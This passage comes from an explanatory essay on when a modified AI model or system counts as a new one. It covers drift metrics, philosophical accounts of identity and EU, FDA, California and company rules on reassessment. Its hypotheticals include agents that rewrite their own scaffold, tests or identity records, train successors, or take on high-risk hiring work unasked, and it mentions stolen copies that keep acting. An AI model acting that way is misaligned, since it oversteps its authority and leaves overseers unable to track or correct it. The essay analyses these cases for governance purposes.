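For versions 0 to 3, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. After 50 updates, every answer has changed, but the score is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. So the score rises as the agent drifts further from where it started. Perrier and Bennett also measured each description an agent gave of itself against its starting description, which avoids the problem.

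One way to repair the rule is to measure from a fixed baseline, and another is to add up all the changes. In this table, the fourth update undoes the third.

| Version | Changed since the previous version | Different from version 0 | Total changes so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

When each version is compared with a baseline, version 3 fails and version 4 passes again. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) uses a compact summary of an agent's typical responses to a standard set of inputs as the baseline, and looks for drift from it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) instead uses a written statement of the agent's mission, values and habits, prepared in advance, and tests how well different models adhere to it. But two versions can both be close to the baseline without being close to each other. If one version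 changes answers 1 to 5 and another changes answers 6 to 10, both pass, although they differ from each other on all 10.

The running total has the opposite fault. If an agent keeps switching between two answers, its total will eventually exceed any limit, even if the agent ends up where it began. The total is still a sensible trigger for new tests, because each update may have changed something that the 100 questions don't cover.

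### Ferrario's account

Ferrario requires equality instead of closeness. Two AI systems are the same if they have the same intended function, the same list of required qualities, and the same level of success in meeting those requirements. The list might include accuracy, safety and fairness, and a formula combines the measurements into one level. In a toy example, accuracy of 90% or more gives level 1, accuracy from 70% up to 90% gives level 0.5, and anything lower gives 0. A system whose accuracy drops from 95% to 92% therefore still counts as the same system. Equality is transitive, so no chain of small steps can make systems with different levels count as the same.

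The drawback of this test is its sharp boundary. A fall from 99% to 90% leaves the system the same, but a further fall to 89% makes it a different one. A rise from 89% to 90% also makes it a different system, because the level changes. Adding a requirement can have the same effect. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes software that sorts emergency patients by priority. Its provider adds fairness limits and a new kind of explanation. Unless the provider planned for these additions in the original documents, the hospital now has a different system.

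This looks too strict for everyday use, where people say their software has improved, not that it has ceased to exist. Ferrario replies by defining the levels as broad plateaus that combine several qualities, so that a small loss of accuracy needn't matter if safety remains high. That deals with small fluctuations, but someone has to decide where each plateau ends, and Ferrario accepts that the weighting depends on the designer and the setting.

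In other ways the account is too loose. Ferrario describes two parcel-sorting machines that contain different networks but count as identical whenever their levels match. The defence is that they are identical only *as sorting robots*. In another example, a vendor offers airports two equally accurate face-recognition systems and charges more for the faster one. Whether they are the same system depends on whether speed is on the list, so whoever writes the list can largely decide the answer.

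Repairs also pose a problem. Ferrario imagines a fitness app that develops a fault and loses quality until engineers replace its model and restore the original level, and concludes that the old app did not persist. But the formal definition compares only two moments, and the app has the same function, list and level at launch and after the repair. Ferrario says elsewhere that a continuous path must connect the two moments, which would explain the conclusion, but this requirement causes a problem when there are copies. Suppose a second copy of the app never develops the fault. It is the same as the first copy at launch, stays the same throughout, and is the same as the first copy again after the repair. By transitivity, the repaired app is the same as the original, which contradicts Ferrario's conclusion.

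The account works better as a test of whether one system can stand in for another. A hospital deciding whether it can still rely on last year's evaluation needs to know about the software's function, requirements and performance, but not whether it is strictly the same system.

### Systems that edit their own tests

All these repairs need something fixed, such as a baseline or a list of requirements. Perrier asks what happens when a system can edit that too. The argument involves three operations: an update, the tests the system uses to tell its own features apart, and a self-description built from those tests. The system has an unconditional identity if some property survives all three. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning it depends on someone choosing a part to treat as fixed.

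Suppose a pricing agent gets 80 of 100 test questions right. The pass mark is 75, so the agent describes itself as passing. An update then raises the pass mark to 85 and changes nothing else. The agent's description is "passes" if it was written before the update and kept, but "fails" if it was written afterwards. Perrier proves that when an update changes the tests, the order of updating and self-description generally matters in this way, except where the effects cancel out. The agent therefore can't rely on its self-description to establish that it is still the same.

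Perrier concludes that such a system has no unconditional identity, but the proof supports something weaker. If the agent can rewrite its tests but not its serial number, the number survives every update, test and self-description, so it meets Perrier's definition. Perrier concedes that lasting properties remain possible under an extra condition that most candidates would fail. A serial number is a weak form of identity, since the agent could keep it while changing everything its owner cares about. If the agent can also edit the number, nothing guarantees that any property will last.

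A possible response is to judge each change by the standards in force before it, as the Gödel machine does. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current goals. Anticipation matters because an agent that looked only one update ahead could approve 50 small changes in a row and end up with goals it would have rejected at the start.

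### When the environment can edit the agent

Theories of AI usually place the agent outside its environment, so the two exchange actions and observations but nothing can damage the agent. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove this protection in two steps. First, they store the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each time step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it gets. An engineer who installs an update counts as part of the environment. Second, they have the environment do the agent's computing, so there is no separate processor.

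They evaluate a starting program by its expected future. If h is the history so far and π is a possible next state of the agent, then

V(h) = sum over all π of P(π given h) × [γ × u(h, π) + V(h, π)]

Here P is the probability that the environment produces π, u is the utility of the resulting history, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The designer can write only a starting program of limited length, but after that π can be any size and could even cover the whole environment. Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

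Orseau and Ring describe an agent in a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives somewhere in the grid. The heart may drift out of the original square, and none of the cells that first held it need still be involved. They list "Who is the agent?" as an open question and suggest possible answers, including the starting program and the utility function.

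Their formula only scores histories, so it can be applied without deciding whether a changed system is still the same one. But whoever writes the utility function chooses what has to survive. For the survival agent it was every bit of the code, and in the grid it is one pattern. The framework therefore makes the choice of test explicit but gives no reason to prefer one test over another.

### Whether outside records can settle it

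People rarely worry about the identity of ordinary software because they keep records of it. Perrier accepts that version control, release systems and cryptographic checks can track that identity. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) extend the idea to agents, defining a lasting agent by its identity file, memory and code, together with a record of how each has changed and who may continue the agent. Under their definition, the language model, the software that runs it and the computer are all replaceable.

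Zhao and Zhao followed one agent as it moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched from a GPT model run by OpenAI's Codex to a Claude model run by Claude Code, and then switched from Slack to Telegram. Its identity file, memory, code version and 22 old task numbers stayed intact. By their standard it was the same agent throughout, even though a different company's model was producing its answers.

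Records can be used to choose between perfect copies of an agent, but inspection cannot, because the copies have the same name and memories and would give the same answers about who they are. Zhao and Zhao's system gives the authorised copy a new number each time it moves and blocks the old host from acting. Perrier likewise holds that when a system splits into several descendants, an outside rule has to determine which one succeeds it.

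This reply works when the agent can't alter the records and everyone concerned respects them. Zhao and Zhao assume trustworthy custodians and exclude stolen copies that have their own working passwords. Such a copy can keep sending emails regardless of what is in the official record. If the agent can edit the record, an update can change the record too, and Perrier's problem returns.

Accurate records can establish which agent a shop authorised to set its prices, but not whether that agent still sets them well. The shop could replace a good model with a bad one, and the record would correctly show the same agent. Zhao and Zhao say that their results don't establish equivalent behaviour.

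### One agent, four changes

Suppose the shop's pricing agent changes in four ways, one after another:

1. It rewrites its scaffold, which changes 3 of its answers to 100 test questions.
2. It fine-tunes its own model on a year of sales, which changes 4 more.
3. It moves to another company's chip, which changes none.
4. It trains a new model from scratch to take over the job. The successor differs on 30 answers from both the original agent and the latest version.

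The table shows whether the agent counts as the same after each change. Each row compares it with the agent just before the change, unless the row refers to the original.

| Test | Scaffold | Fine-tuning | New chip | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same physical parts | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it uses the same machines |
| Same code and weights | No | No | Yes, apart from chip-specific software | No |
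| Unbroken descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, its weights are new |
| Same function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At most 5 answers changed | Yes (3) | Yes (4) | Yes (0) | No (30) |
| At most 5 changed from the original | Yes (3) | No (7) | No (7) | No (30) |
| Ferrario's account | If its level is unchanged | If its level is unchanged | If its level is unchanged | If its level and requirements are unchanged |
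| Zhao and Zhao's records | Yes, with a new code version | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it takes over the identity file, memory and authority |

Moving to a new chip ends an instance but keeps the model, so it matters only to someone tracking the machines. Fine-tuning creates a new model within the same line, and at this step comparison with the previous version becomes misleading. The agent passes that comparison with 4 changed answers, but 7 have changed since the shop first tested it.

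The tests conflict most over the successor, which inherits no weights but does the same job and may take over the old agent's name and notes. Which test the shop should use depends on what it needs to know. To reproduce an old error, an engineer needs a bit-for-bit match, including the agent's notes. To decide whether the original safety tests still apply, the shop needs to compare the current system's behaviour with that of the version that passed them. To find out who authorised a price, it needs the records.

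The choice becomes urgent if the old agent keeps running after its successor starts. Both have the same function, pricing the shop's goods, and may meet the requirements equally well. If one sets a price of 61 and the other 60, the clerk can't use their similarity to decide between them, and the shop needs a rule for which agent's price the till uses.

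## How laws and AI companies decide that a model or system is new

Lawmakers have to decide in advance what makes a model or system new, because this determines who must repeat safety checks, who must write new documentation and who pays if the product hurts someone. The EU has the most detailed rules. They give different duties to companies that supply models and companies that supply systems, so the first step is to work out whether the model or the system has changed.

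### Where a model ends and a system begins

Regulators have rarely defined "AI model". Sun and colleagues searched academic papers and policy documents and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of a model. They count only the weights and architecture as the model. The table shows where some other parts belong.

| Part | Belongs to | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | The model | It consists of trained numbers and can't work alone |
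| User's prompt | Neither | It is input that passes through the system |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The system, if stored with the product | It contains no trained numbers |
| Retrieved documents | The system, if their database is part of the product | The model only reads them while running |
| Input and output filters | Usually the system | Some contain trained numbers, which makes them harder to place |

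Companies use the labels "model" and "system" inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product around the model. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling a model with other components shouldn't change anyone's duties, because the supplier of the bundle is still supplying a model.

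A Shanghai court relied on a similar distinction in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held the developers responsible, rather than the underlying model, because components of the system had drawn out the obscene answers.

These definitions help locate a change, but they don't determine how large it has to be before the model or system counts as new, and Sun and colleagues don't claim they do.

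### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, grade students or control a safety function in a machine. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has gone on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The recital mentions a new operating system or software architecture as changes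 that might affect compliance. Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the new system and takes on the provider's duties.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they were postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products like machinery. The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

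The definition is easiest to apply when the purpose changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original provider didn't anticipate these changes in its assessment, the retailer has probably made a new system and become its provider.

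Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups of people.
- It changes how much each criterion counts, using a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

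The third change alters no code or training data, but it could determine who gets an interview. CERRE would like official guidance with examples of changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that don't. The Commission had still not issued this guidance in June 2026.

In all these cases the result depends partly on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. A provider that describes its future updates broadly has to do more work at the start, but fewer of its later changes will count as substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change to identical systems, and only one would have a new system. This is reasonable for a regulator, who mainly needs to know whether anyone has already checked the change, though it makes little sense as a theory of identity.

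A new assessment also needn't repeat everything. CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company can keep the tests and documents for aspects the modification doesn't affect.

The Act is less helpful for comparing copies of a system. Ferrario reads substantial modification as the Act's test for whether a system has persisted, but finds no equivalent test for whether two systems are the same at one moment. In Ferrario's example, a provider has licensed its emergency-room software to twelve institutions, and engineers at one hospital modify their copy. The Act has a procedure for deciding whether that copy is new, but no clear procedure for deciding whether a fault found in it counts as evidence about the other eleven.

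Connected systems cause a different problem, because a change to one can affect how well another works. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor retrains its model, as its approved plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second vendor tested its alarm with the old scores, so the alarm may now work worse although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat systems whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person as one system. That helps to decide whether the combination is high-risk, but not which vendor has to reassess it.

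### Changes approved in advance

Many AI systems would need constant reassessment if every retraining counted as a substantial modification. Article 43(4) therefore makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

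The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, they can instead have planned changes authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

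Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer would not need a new application to release a version that finds 96%, but would need one for a version that finds 93%. A version that looks for tumours would be outside the plan however accurate it was, because it has a different intended use.

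Some researchers doubt that anyone can describe such changes well enough in advance. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no way to calculate a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning would alter a model's behaviour, and that they don't expect one soon. The X-ray plan doesn't require such a prediction, because the manufacturer tests each retrained version before deciding whether to release it. This works for updates that arrive in batches. A system that adjusts its weights after every patient leaves no time for the test, so its provider would have to rely on a prediction that Pacchiardi and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make.

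### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot has no single intended purpose, so the definition for high-risk systems can't apply to it unchanged. The AI Act sets separate duties for the providers of these models, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk.

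The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

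For many language models, the rule is really about the amount of new data. The guidelines give an approximation for training compute,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. If a modifier trains all the weights on D′ new tokens, the factors 6 and P cancel, and the condition becomes

D′ > D / 3

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens. A company would have to train it on more than 12 trillion further tokens to meet the criterion. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet it, and the rule is meant mostly for future ones.

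Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit of one third is 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company then updates the model four times, using 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. Each update is below the limit, but together they use 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule about adding updates together, but there are reasons to read one into it. The compute figure is only an indication of a significant change, and four updates can together make a significant change. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines also define training compute as a cumulative amount. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the threshold to "the modification or fine-tuning", which suggests that each update is counted separately. Someone could even argue that each updated model becomes the original for the next update, so the limit would rise with every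 step, from 1 × 10²⁵ to 1.13 × 10²⁵, 1.27 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵.

Adding the updates together seems the better reading, at least when one company makes them all. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by splitting a long training run into four parts. But if four unconnected companies each make one update, there seems to be little reason to hold the last one responsible for the other three updates. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

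The result also depends on what the modifier knows. Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10²⁵. In the example, the first update alone would exceed this. So the same update could make one company a provider but not another that knows the original model's training compute.

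If the original developer makes the four updates, no limit applies. The guidelines treat everything the developer does after the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text applies the compute threshold only to downstream companies. Two identical files of weights could therefore differ in status only because of who trained them. A customer who added 34% to a model's training compute would have a new model, even though the developer could double the compute and still have the same one.

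A developer still has duties when its modified model counts as the same model. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life. It must also add up the compute it uses. For example, if it releases a model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later plans another 0.3 × 10²⁵, the model will still be the same one, but its total will pass 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this will happen. A downstream company that crosses the one-third line takes on duties of its own. These cover only the modification, such as the new data, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the company must also do the risk assessment.

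The total also depends on what counts as training. For models with systemic risk, a company must include the computing it used to generate private training data, even data it discarded. If it generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. It can leave out the computing used for tests of the finished model and for failed experiments. If it trains a small model to imitate a large one, it can also leave out the computing used to train the large one.

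### Liability and disclosure

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people for injuries, damaged property and some other losses caused by defective products. It explicitly includes software and applies to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. Where safety legislation has its own test for a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

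A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product, is liable as a manufacturer. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new period. According to the directive's Recital 40, this can happen through a software update or through an AI system's continuous learning, so an AI product could become legally new without a new release.

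California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is mainly about disclosure. It applies to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later training by the developer. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 sets no figure for "substantially", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law would not cover the model in the example above, because its total is 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations even after four updates.

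### What makes companies test again

Leading AI companies also have rules for when to repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to do a full assessment if a model had four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully assessed. Doubling both the algorithm's efficiency and the amount of computing would have met this threshold. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements would also have triggered a full assessment. This second rule would have covered a series of small updates, which the one-third rule may miss.

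Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. The new version relies on risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to discuss how that model affects the latest report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. A model whose weights haven't changed can also need new evaluation if OpenAI changes the conditions of its use so much that the existing reports no longer apply, for example by letting customers fine-tune it.

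In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

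Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved from numerical thresholds towards judgement. "Significantly more capable" is closer to what matters than a multiple of compute, but outsiders can't check it as easily, and the company that decides whether a model meets that standard also wants to release it.

### Cheap changes with large effects

The rules differ in what they measure and in the baseline they use.

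| Rule | What it measures | Baseline | Can a scaffold change count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and intended purpose | First conformity assessment | Yes |
| Commission's one-third rule | Training compute | Original model's training | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Performance, purpose and risk, unless safety law has its own test | Manufacturer's risk assessment | Yes |
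| FDA change plans | Safety, effectiveness and intended use | Authorised device and plan | Yes |
| SB 53 | Compute, then the developer's own criteria | Existing frontier model | Depends on those criteria |
| Company frameworks | Mainly capability | Last evaluation or report | Sometimes |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the least closely related to what people care about. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, an evolved scaffold roughly tripled the share of coding tasks that one model solved. The search for that scaffold took a lot of computing, but none of it updated the model's weights, so by the one-third rule the size of the modification was zero. Conversely, a company could use more than a third of the original compute to train a model further on text much like its original training data, and the model might behave almost as before.

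The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but defends it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Another good reason to use compute is that a company can calculate it before training starts and so know what duties it will have. If those duties depended on a test of behaviour, the company would find out only after training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues examine how to test whether two models behave differently. A test could compare the models' levels of ability in various areas or their answers to each question. These methods can give different results. If one version fails only questions 1 to 20 of a 100-question test and the next fails only questions 21 to 40, both score 80, but on 40 questions one is right and the other wrong. Under either method, moving a model to other hardware doesn't make it new if its behaviour stays the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave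 policymakers to decide how much difference makes a model new, and accept that this choice has no objective answer.

Sorting changes by technique doesn't work much better. Sun and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that classes system prompts and retrieved documents as insubstantial modifications, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) as a substantial one. But a jailbreak can be just a prompt, in which case it uses the same technique as a system prompt and is classed differently only because of its effect.

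Prompting is still subject to some regulation. In a high-risk system, a new prompt can be a substantial modification, and CERRE lists revised system prompts, agent scaffolding and altered filters among the changes that guidance should cover. A company that writes a prompt telling a general chatbot to rank job applicants, and builds a recruiting tool around it, becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. The original developer of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing that risk.

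The Act's rules for new models and for high-risk systems can both miss a product that becomes more capable without further training. Suppose a company takes someone else's general-purpose model and builds a scaffold that makes it far better at finding security flaws in software. The company hasn't trained anything, so it isn't the provider of a new model. It isn't the provider of a high-risk system either, unless the product is for one of the Act's high-risk purposes. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare the product with, which CERRE notes is true of general-purpose systems as a whole. Lowering the one-third threshold wouldn't help, because building the scaffold used no training compute. A rule that covered this case would have to be based on what the whole system can do, as parts of the company frameworks are meant to be.

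CERRE also suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates to a high-risk system amounts to a substantial modification. It warns that this would add to companies' costs and wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the project or gave input to it, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper. The checks seem worth the cost for systems that affect people's jobs or health, because comparing each version only with the last would miss gradual drift.

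### The pricing agent under these rules

The shop's pricing agent rewrote its scaffold, fine-tuned its model, moved to another chip and trained a successor. Most of these rules would not apply to any of the four changes, because setting the prices of ordinary goods isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk purposes, the shop isn't a frontier developer, and a wrong price doesn't injure anyone. To compare the rules, we can imagine a retailer's agent for ranking job applicants going through the same changes after the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

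| Change | Rule for high-risk systems | One-third rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New scaffold | New system if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Not a new model |
| Fine-tuning | The same, unless the provider planned for it | New model only above a third of the original compute |
| New chip | Probably the same system, if its answers and safeguards are unaffected | Not a new model |
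| Successor | New system, unless the first assessment covered such a replacement | Doesn't apply, because nobody modified the old model |

The successor shows the difference between the two kinds of rule most clearly. It is a new model because someone trained it from scratch. Whether it is legally a new general-purpose model depends on its size and range of abilities. As a guide, the Commission looks for more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A small network that can only rank applicants would not qualify. But replacing the old model with the successor still changes the recruiting system, and the retailer would have to ask whether anyone had assessed that change.

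Moving a system to a new chip might affect whether it complies with the AI Act. The Act's example of a change that may affect compliance is a new operating system, which users might never notice. A provider who moves a system to new machines should therefore at least check that its accuracy, logging and security have not changed.

### When no person ordered the change

All these rules apply to the person or organisation responsible for a modification. Under the AI Act, a provider is a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body. An AI agent is none of these, so it can't be the provider of its own next version, and someone else must take on the provider's duties.

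If the agent fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the shop has started the training, at least through its agent, but the developer holds the weights. According to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, who made the modification in this kind of case depends on the circumstances, and control of the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the developer might be the modifier when the agent uses its service, and the shop might be when the agent trains a copy on the shop's own servers. Control is a sensible criterion because it applies even if nobody intended the change, and because whoever controls the weights can usually reverse it.

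The AI Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. CERRE considers the rule ill-suited to general-purpose agents with access to a company's files and tools, which could start doing work that would be high-risk in a purpose-built system even though nobody deployed them for it. For example, a manager might ask an agent to "sort out next month's staffing", and it might begin ranking applicants. CERRE asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it.

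The Product Liability Directive comes closest to an answer. Under its Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer of a self-modifying machine therefore can't easily defend itself by arguing that the machine rewrote its own software. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

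A similar principle would suit the AI Act. The provider could be responsible for the kinds of self-modification it built in or failed to prevent, and the customer for any extra permissions it granted, such as access to applicants' files or a budget for training. In the staffing example, the provider would have to show what stops its agent from taking on high-risk work unasked, and the company would have to explain why the agent could open the applications. To assign responsibility, an investigator would need a log of each change and the permission that allowed it, stored where the agent can't edit it.
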